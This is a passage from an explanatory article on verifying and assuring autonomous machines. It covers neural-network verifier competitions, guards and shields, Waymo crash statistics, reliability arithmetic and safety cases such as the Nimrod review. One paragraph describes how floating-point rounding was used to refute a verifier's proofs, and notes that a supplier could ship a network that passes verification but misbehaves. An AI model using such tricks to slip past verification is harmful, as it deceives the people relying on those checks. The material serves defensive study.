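| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers, whose design is related to that of language models, are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved because transformers contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already made these transformers unusually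 small so that tools would have a chance of solving the problems, and the transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The traffic-sign results matter most for driverless cars. The three networks correctly classified 82% to 96% of German signs in ordinary tests. But when the competition allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps per pixel, α,β-CROWN found a misclassified image in 36 of 45 problems, and no tool proved robustness in any of them.

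### False proofs and rounding errors

Neural-network verifiers have bugs too. According to Ladner and colleagues, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. False counterexamples are easy to detect because anyone can run the network on them, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds an input that refutes it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner did. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have escaped detection. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers elsewhere.

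The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would also help people judge verifiers written by AI. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build one such verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second and received no penalties.

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a network that differs from the one that runs. The proof usually assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one binary digit too many, and the computer may round it to 2⁵³. Calculated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ then gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and software, so its outputs may differ from those in the proof.

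Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to refute a complete verifier's proofs in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust. They then searched within the permitted distance of the dimmed image for the image closest to changing class, and made tiny random changes to it. For some images, the rounding errors changed the network's classification, which the verifier had "proved" impossible.

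Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that this is not enough, because those verifiers still bound the network's exact result, which can differ from its output on a particular machine. None of the eight verifiers tested was reliable for deployed networks. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network that passes verification and misbehaves on the customer's hardware.

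Rounding errors are tiny, so they usually matter only for inputs very close to the border between two classes. A car is unlikely to meet such an image by chance, but an attacker can search for one. Developers can make the proof account for these errors by choosing one number format and one order of additions for the car's computer and having the verifier follow both exactly. They can also use fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

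### Proving a guard around the network

Engineers can also verify a simpler component that limits what the network can do, instead of verifying the network itself. Suppose a learned planner drives the delivery robot from the first example, and a guard applies the brakes whenever the gap to an obstacle shrinks to 1.425 m. Under the same assumptions as before, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it holds however bad or large the planner is.

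The Simplex architecture is a general version of this idea. It combines an unproved controller that performs well, a simple backup controller, and a switch that hands over to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers prove only the backup and the switch. The supervisor that Hasuo recommends for RSS works this way. For the switch to act in time, the system has to measure the position and speed of every relevant object to within a known error, which the proof can include. If the delivery robot's distance readings may be up to 10 cm too long, the guard has to brake at a reading of 1.525 m. But this margin doesn't help if the sensors miss an obstacle.

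A shield blocks individual actions instead of taking over. Before deployment, a program searches a model of the system and its surroundings for actions that could lead to a violation, and the shield later blocks them. The stop-sign rule from Fulton and colleagues restricts a car's acceleration in the same way. A shield depends on perception correctly identifying the current situation. If the vision software puts a cyclist in the wrong lane, the shield will permit actions that would be safe only if the cyclist were there. The model also has to include everything that other road users might do.

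In a video game, Fulton and colleagues penalised the network during training for each blocked action, to teach it to stay within the shield's limits. The network performed worse and still did not learn to avoid unsafe situations, so the shield remained necessary.

A runtime monitor can check a proof's assumptions during operation, for example by comparing the car's actual braking with the value in the model. Perception is harder to monitor because the monitor has no list of the pedestrians actually present. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents an indirect check for a self-parking car. The monitor uses measurements of conditions such as light, rain and fog to estimate how far to trust the learned object detector. This assumes that the measurements are right and that the detector's past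 performance in such conditions is a good guide to its current performance.

The limits for such a monitor can also come from data, and then they too need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived some of theirs from simulated drives. One pair of rules permits fairly fast driving in heavy rain if visibility is below about 2.6 km, but not if it is better. A safety limit should be stricter when visibility is worse, so these rules probably reflect a quirk of the simulations.

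Their parking car also has a more basic weakness, which is that its emergency brake works only if the learned detector reports an obstacle. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner and the brake fail together. A guard with its own sensor avoids this. Radar or a laser scanner can measure the distance to objects ahead without classifying them, so engineers can write the braking condition in terms of distance instead of having to define "pedestrian". But the car may also brake for a drifting plastic bag, and a laser scanner can miss glass because its light passes through. The emergency braking that Uber disabled in Tempe could have been a separate guard.

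### End-to-end driving and spoken instructions

Many driverless cars first produce a list of objects with their positions and speeds and then plan a path around them. A guard can use that list, although the list may be wrong. An end-to-end system goes directly from camera images to steering and braking, so it need not produce one. If it doesn't, developers who want a guard have to add a second perception system.

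Fulton and colleagues did this for the game Road Runner. Their program located only the things the player must avoid, a car and a coyote, and a monitor blocked moves that would lead to a collision. The network learned from the images to find the bird seed that the player has to collect. The monitor's perception can therefore be much simpler than the network's, although the proof still depends on the monitor's perception.

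Vision-language-action systems also take instructions in ordinary language. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that this creates new hazards. For instance, a car might obey a passenger's instruction to reverse without checking for people behind it. The researchers' safety case for one such system, SimLingo, needs separate claims that it rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the traffic situation, so a list of forbidden phrases would not be enough. The case covers SimLingo only in a simulator.

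Local robustness is a poor fit for instructions. "Stop before the crossing" and "stop after the crossing" differ by one word but call for different actions, while two instructions without a word in common can mean the same thing. The 2026 competition included 1,080 problems about small networks that classify sentences. A language model first turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tools had to prove that every point in a box around several rewordings received the same class. The winner proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the 30 numbers.

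A guard on the car's movements does not have to interpret a passenger's instructions. If the passenger says "reverse", the guard only has to establish that the space behind the car is free, which requires a sensor that covers that space. But the guard needs a proved rule for every kind of dangerous movement. A guard that only prevents collisions with stationary objects would let the car obey an instruction to drive through a red light.

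## How much confidence can operating records and proofs give?

A guard can rule out the kinds of collision that someone has written a rule for, but we also need to know how often the whole car will hurt people. The direct way to find out is to drive it and count how often people are hurt, which takes a very long time when the harm is rare.

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile, and what happens on one mile has no influence on any other. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). A developer who wants to claim that the rate is no higher than λ has to drive so far that a car with exactly that rate would probably have killed someone. For a confidence level C, this means setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C, which gives

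n = −ln(1 − C)/λ.

In 2013, the rate for US drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With C = 0.95, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

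All of those miles must be free of deaths. By the same reasoning, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Meeting the requirement would show only that the car is no worse than the average driver. Showing that it is ten times safer takes ten times as many miles.

### When the car or the road changes

The calculation assumes a constant rate, but developers keep changing the software. An update may remove one fault and introduce another, so strictly the count should restart at zero with every release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few miles per release for firm conclusions. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Pooling is reasonable for judging how safe the fleet has been so far, but it is little help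 in predicting the safety of next week's release, which Waymo assesses by other methods.

A new city changes how often the car meets each kind of difficulty. None of the cities in Waymo's data has much snow, for example, so millions of safe miles in those cities provide no evidence about how safely its cars drive in snow. A new type of road can also bring different difficulties. On a freeway, a car has to deal with higher speeds and closed ramps, and stopping is more dangerous than on a city street.

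### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On city streets, they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. These figures include every injury crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, regardless of fault. The table shows the main types.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
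|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Car and pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Car and cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Car and motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

The reduction for crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95%, but it rests on about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so allowing for chance, the reduction could be anything from 85%, which is still a large improvement, to 99%.

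Waymo acknowledges that deaths are still too rare to measure. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then killed by another car. Neither death was clearly Waymo's fault. Human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, or about 2.3 crashes over the same distance. Two crashes are therefore almost no evidence that Waymos are either more or less deadly than human drivers.

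### Is the human benchmark fair?

The 3.77 figure is an estimate. Waymo starts from police reports in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It then raises the figure to account for the injury crashes, about 32%, that people don't report to the police. Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, where Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

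Critics first object that the company is judging itself. Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that nobody yet knows, and quoted an expert who had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. A writer at The Argument, who disclosed being married to a Google employee, replied that anyone can download the crash reports. The writer also accused Zipper of mixing two kinds of crash rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has crashed after 100 miles. Using the first number for people and the second for robotaxis makes the robotaxis look twice as dangerous.

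In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines*. They read hundreds of crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to report it, and other companies publish little or nothing.

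The sample also gives much less certain estimates for rarer types of crash. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and the interval for its crash rate runs from 62% below that of human drivers to more than three times as high. It had no fatal crashes, but average drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none over the same distance, because their expected number was only about 1.1.

The choice of benchmark greatly affects how large Waymo's safety advantage appears. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. They used police reports from the whole urban area, without correcting for unreported crashes or for Waymo's concentration on busier streets. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 with their benchmark is biased against Waymo, because Waymo counts every alleged injury, but its cars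 still have 47% fewer injury crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many fewer.

Injury comparisons are also biased because many driverless cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from all companies with human ones. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. This is a good answer because it removes the bias from empty cars, so nobody has to estimate its size.

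The average driver may also be too low a standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out that the average includes the worst drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo compares its software with an alert, sober driver in simulated conflicts, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober. A New York group instead compared Waymo with professional drivers and, according to Miller (2026), who rejects the finding, reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a higher rate of serious ones per mile. For-hire drivers are a sensible comparison for a robotaxi, but Waymo has had so few serious crashes that a handful of cases can change the result.

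### What an average can hide

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June, and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

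CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other repeated failures. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several had passed stopped school buses, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were driving into flooded streets.

The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo could truthfully answer that nobody was hurt in the incident on Route 101 and that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both statements can be right, because the 95% figure comes from city streets and crash statistics don't include a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone.

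An average can hide even a failure that injures people. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction site, and that at those sites a Waymo is ten times as likely as a human driver to injure someone. Over 271 million miles, Waymos would drive about 27,000 miles past such sites and cause about one extra injury crash, on top of roughly 180. The overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

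The incident on Route 101 also casts doubt on the assumption that failures are independent. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, presumably because they run the same software. A human driver's bad judgement mostly affects one car, but a fault in a fleet's software can affect every car that meets the same situation. A long record without a particular failure is therefore weaker evidence if the fleet has seldom met the situation that triggers it.

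### What a proof adds

A proof can cover situations too rare to show up in a driving record, as long as they fall within its model and assumptions. To combine the two, an assessor needs a way to express both as numbers. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives one for systems with two parts, called channels. Channel A is complex and sometimes fails, and channel B is a backup so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail when needed.

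The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor.

With two ordinary channels, an assessor cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities. If each fails once in 1,000 emergencies, they will fail together more often than once in a million, because an emergency that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this by asking whether B has any fault at all, instead of how often it fails:

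1. The system fails in an emergency only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance that both fail is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not depend on which emergency occurs. Once the two probabilities are known, the assessor can multiply them.

If channel A fails in one emergency in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that channel B is imperfect, the chance that both fail in an emergency is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. By the mileage formula, showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ through testing alone would take 3 million emergencies without a failure. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁴ for channel A takes 30,000, and the proof and analysis of channel B replace the rest of the testing.

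The result depends on several conditions:

- **B must really be perfect, not only proved correct.** If its specification is wrong, B may satisfy the proof and still fail.
- **Either channel must be able to make the system safe.** A reactor can shut down, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may not be safe.
- **The channels must share as little as possible.** The self-parking car whose emergency brake relied on the planner's own object detector would not qualify.
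- **Doubts about A must be separate from doubts about B.** If the engineers misunderstood what the system has to do, both channels may be wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby add a probability to allow for shared causes, and suggest 10⁻⁵. In the example, this raises the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the original product. Improving either channel then barely reduces the total, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared causes.

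A backup can also cause harm by acting when it should not. In 1997 American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled and rolled so fast that a monitor classified the readings as faulty. The monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. It had worked as specified, but its designers had treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible.

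The 1% is the hardest figure to justify. Littlewood and Rushby write that there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection", and the values they suggest are expert judgements. One could count how many earlier systems of similar size, built and proved in the same way, turned out to have faults. But by the mileage formula, supporting a figure of 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 such systems, all without faults. A valid proof does not by itself justify 1% either. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in three verified systems, though these were far more complicated than a brake guard.

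Assessors can at least state how uncertain they are. Littlewood and Rushby report the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% sure that A's figure is at most 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that B's is at most 10⁻², can be 85% sure that the system's is at most 10⁻⁶.

### Combining prior belief with miles

An assessor can also use a proof through Bayesian statistics. The assessor starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the road test, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But few people can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the answer.

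*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative form of Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". Simulations, the history of similar designs and proofs about the car's safety systems could support such a belief. The method uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence.

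Let θ be the strength of the belief, q the death rate the developers aimed for, and p the higher rate they want to claim. If there are no deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly q and the rest just above p, because a car that narrowly misses the claim is the hardest bad car to detect. After n miles these two weights have shrunk to θe^(−qn) and (1 − θ)e^(−pn). Requiring the first to make up a share C of the total gives

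n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − q).

The table applies this to the claim that a car is at least as safe as a human driver, with 95% confidence. The last column gives the total mileage needed if one death occurs. It uses the more general theorem by Zhao and colleagues and their assumption that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

| Belief that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
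|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| Not used (classical method) | 275 million | 435 million |

Strong evidence before the road test can reduce the driving required by about 200 million miles. That reduction also gives developers a reason to exaggerate their initial confidence, since the formula requires no driving if that confidence is 95%. An assessor therefore needs to examine the grounds for that confidence as carefully as the driving record.

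One death reverses the advantage. Under the worst prior, a good car is now almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death counts heavily against the car being good. The size of this effect depends on the assumed minimum rate. Raising that rate from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² reduces the miles needed from 1.56 billion to about 920 million, so an assessor using this conservative method still has to defend the inputs.

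Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens when the car moves to a new city or receives a new version of its software. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles required in the first row. If the assessor is certain that the change makes the car no less safe, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% certain, the car needs about 19 million more, and at 80% it needs about 170 million more. The last figure is larger than 69 million because the assessor's strong belief was about the old city or version, and only a weaker belief carries over to the new one.

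*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines a milder change, from winter to summer driving in the same city with the same software. Its example assumes 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, because difficult situations made up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. Even then, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and more winter evidence helped less and less.

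Both methods use old miles as evidence only if there is reason to believe the new conditions are no worse. Weather records can provide that reason for a move from winter to summer. After the incidents in the construction zones, Waymo would find it hard to argue the same for a move from city streets to freeways, so its 271 million miles can provide little support for claims about freeway driving.

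## How is the evidence assembled into a case that outsiders can test?

A developer seeking permission to operate an autonomous machine may offer proofs, test reports, driving records and expert opinions. From these alone, a regulator cannot tell how they support the claim that the machine is safe, or what is missing. A safety case sets out the reasoning along with the evidence. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers introduced structured safety cases in the 1970s and began to organise the arguments around explicit claims in the 1990s.

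A safety case has four ingredients:

- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops when radiation is dangerously high".
- Evidence is a record of something that people observed, measured or calculated.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one.
- Context describes the conditions to which a claim applies. In their case for the driving system SimLingo, for example, Yu and colleagues record that it uses a camera as its sensor and that other road users behave randomly.

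### A fragment for an inspection robot

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety case as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal splits into smaller ones. Rounded boxes give context, and circles at the bottom refer to the evidence, called solutions.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures the radiation at four stops. A controller called the safety wrapper checks every command before it reaches the motors. If the radiation exceeds a limit R₁, the wrapper slows the robot down. Above a higher limit, R₂, it halts the robot, which then waits for someone to retrieve it. Part of a safety case for such a robot could look like this:

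- Goal 1: The robot slows down or halts wherever the radiation exceeds the limits.
  - Context: Patrols of one storage hall on a fixed route, with limits R₁ and R₂.
  - Strategy: Argue separately that the robot measures the radiation, chooses the right speed and obeys its own command.
  - Goal 2: The sensor reports the radiation to within 10%. Solution: calibration records.
  - Goal 3: The wrapper commands the right speed after every reading. Solution: a formal proof by model checking.
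  - Goal 4: The motors carry out each command within half a second. Solution: braking tests on the floor of the hall.

The proof for Goal 3 has two parts. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a specification that allows only one command after each reading: speed 2 for safe radiation, 1 for a warning and 0 for a critical level. But the specification only forbids wrong sequences of events, so a wrapper that took a reading and then did nothing would satisfy it. To rule this out, the researchers also proved that the wrapper never gets stuck, by checking all 209 states of their model.

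Both parts are about a model, while Goal 3 is about a robot. The case therefore needs further claims before the proof counts as evidence for the goal:

| Further claim | Possible evidence | A doubt that an assessor could raise |
|---|---|---|
| The formula expresses the goal | Review by someone who did not write it; trials on deliberately faulty models | A faulty robot may satisfy the formula |
| The model fits the robot | Comparison of the model with recorded patrols | Real readings may arrive late or out of order |
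| The assumptions hold | Sensor checks before each patrol | Radiation may damage the electronics |
| The model checker is sound | The same check with a second tool | A crash of the tool may look like a success |
| The code matches the model | A proof about the code, or automatic generation of the code from the model | Someone may have changed the code since |

The first row describes a mistake that is easy to make. Abeywickrama and colleagues also used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, for the claim that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Their published formula is

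P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 & sw = 1)],

where F means "eventually", rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means the slower mode. This requires only that the two coincide at some moment. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy it, and a perfect robot would violate it on a patrol without any warnings. The claim needs a formula that covers every warning.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends stating two claims for each piece of evidence, one about what somebody measured and one about what is useful to the case. Here the measured claim is that the model checker found no violation, and the useful claim is that the robot's wrapper commands the right speed. Everything in the table concerns the step from the first claim to the second, and readers can't see that step if the case presents only the useful claim.

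### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan because leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. A safety case produced in 2004–05 had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), describes how the safety case was produced. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the aircraft's manufacturer. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part in it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or had no proper remedy.

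The inquiry called the work a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise". According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Those years were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because the aircraft were ageing and the air force had begun to use them much more heavily.

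Haddon-Cave also warned that GSN's top goal already contains the answer the developer wants, and that a complicated diagram can give false comfort. Some he had seen were yards long. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and his inquiry found that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short and giving operators a major role in writing them.

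### Confirmation bias and thin evidence

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objects more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among her criticisms and notes that they echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

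Leveson has also suggested that a safety case draws the regulator into the developer's way of thinking. In an online discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) replied by asking why the engineers who approve aircraft designs on behalf of the US aviation authority do not "suffer from it in spades". They too review evidence prepared by a manufacturer, yet civil aviation is very safe. The authority's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 weakens this reply, because Boeing's simulator test of pilots' reactions was unrealistic. But the approval also suggests that the bias comes from people assessing their own product, whatever form the assessment takes, and a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge.

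Little is known about whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because the objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. They also point out that hardly anyone has established whether other safety activities work or are worth their cost. Researchers would struggle to measure the effect of safety cases by counting accidents, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write good safety cases probably differ in other ways too.

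### Assurance 2.0: making doubt part of the case

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly as a remedy for confirmation bias. Developers using it must search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, and record how they dealt with each one. Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater rebutting if it is evidence against the claim itself, such as a patrol log that shows the robot at full speed in high radiation. An undercutting defeater shows only that the support for the claim is inadequate, for example because the proof concerns an older version of the wrapper.

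While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim count as unsupported. The developer can resolve it by refuting it with evidence, changing the robot or the argument, or openly accepting the doubt and explaining why the risk is negligible. Under this rule, nobody could have signed off the Nimrod's safety case without either dealing with the fire risk or recording that they accepted it.

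Assurance 2.0 also requires the smaller claims to guarantee the larger one, not just make it likely. This usually takes a "side-claim" about the step from the smaller claims to the larger one. The strategy in the robot's case needs the side-claim that measuring, choosing and obeying are all that Goal 1 requires. That side-claim is false because the robot measures radiation only at its four stops. It could drive through a hot spot between two stops at full speed even if Goals 2, 3 and 4 were all true. The developer would have to add a goal about continuous measurement or limit Goal 1 to the stops.

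Developers can write a "theory", a reusable explanation of when a certain kind of step is valid, because working out the right side-claims anew for every project would be slow and unreliable. A theory of model checking would list the claims in the table above. Specialists could review the theory once, and anyone assessing a particular case would check only whether the developer had applied it correctly.

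To judge how much a piece of evidence E adds to a claim C, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest measures such as

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose the developer offers 50 perfect patrols of a hall without radiation as evidence that the wrapper works. A robot with a broken wrapper would also have completed them, since it never had to slow down. The two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0, so the patrols are worthless as evidence for this claim. Now suppose the robot passes a radioactive test source. If a working wrapper would pass the test 99% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.9 and the evidence is fairly strong. The numbers are guesses, but asking for them makes the developer consider how a faulty robot would behave.

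A separate team can go further and write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

None of this ensures that anyone thinks of the right doubts. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Warwick and the driverless-car company Wayve criticise the method for lacking a standard way to break down a safety claim completely. They propose going through requirements, testing and operation in turn, and asking at each stage about people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. A checklist like this makes gaps less likely, but developers can fill it in as mechanically as the Nimrod's paperwork was filled in.

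### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator might want to know whether a case deserves 90% or 99% confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 proposals for calculating such a figure. They made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that all 12 could produce implausible answers. They knew of little evidence that any such method would give trustworthy results in practice.

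Graydon and Holloway examined an example argument that a system was safe because its developers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When they reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. It should have fallen much further, because eliminating the listed hazards does not show that a system is safe if the list is almost certainly incomplete.

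Bloomfield and Rushby at first multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims. Under this rule, twenty independent claims at 99% each give an overall confidence of 82%, and deleting ten of them raises it to 90%, so a developer could seem to improve the case by removing evidence. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend the rule for general use. Their new method depends on why a claim has several supports. If tests and code analysis address the same concern in different ways, confidence in the larger claim can exceed confidence in either. If the supports cover separate parts of the system, the method takes a weighted average. It then multiplies the result by the confidence in the side-claim that the supports together are enough to establish the larger claim, so an incomplete list of hazards still ruins the argument.

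A case can still have a high average when one of its claims is fatally weak. With equal weights, nineteen claims at 99% and one at 1% average 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors must check the logic before anyone calculates an average, and would reject the case at that stage because of the one bad claim. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the method relies mostly on the assessors' judgement. The figure is more useful for comparing two versions of a case than for measuring safety.

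In interviews, many practitioners shared these doubts and were sceptical that anyone could reduce such a judgement to a number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which tried Assurance 2.0 on advanced AI models, reports one exception among 19 interviewees, who had found that experts could usefully estimate the probabilities needed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a simpler measure, the share of known defeaters (doubts about the case) that the developer has resolved. But a developer who finds five doubts and resolves them all scores better than one who finds twenty and resolves eighteen, even though the second has searched harder.

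A rough number can still show how much a doubt matters. Suppose a case concludes that a robot injures someone at most once in 10 million hours, and an assessor is 95% confident in the case. If the case is wrong, the assessor thinks that the rate could be once in 10,000 hours. The overall estimate is

0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶,

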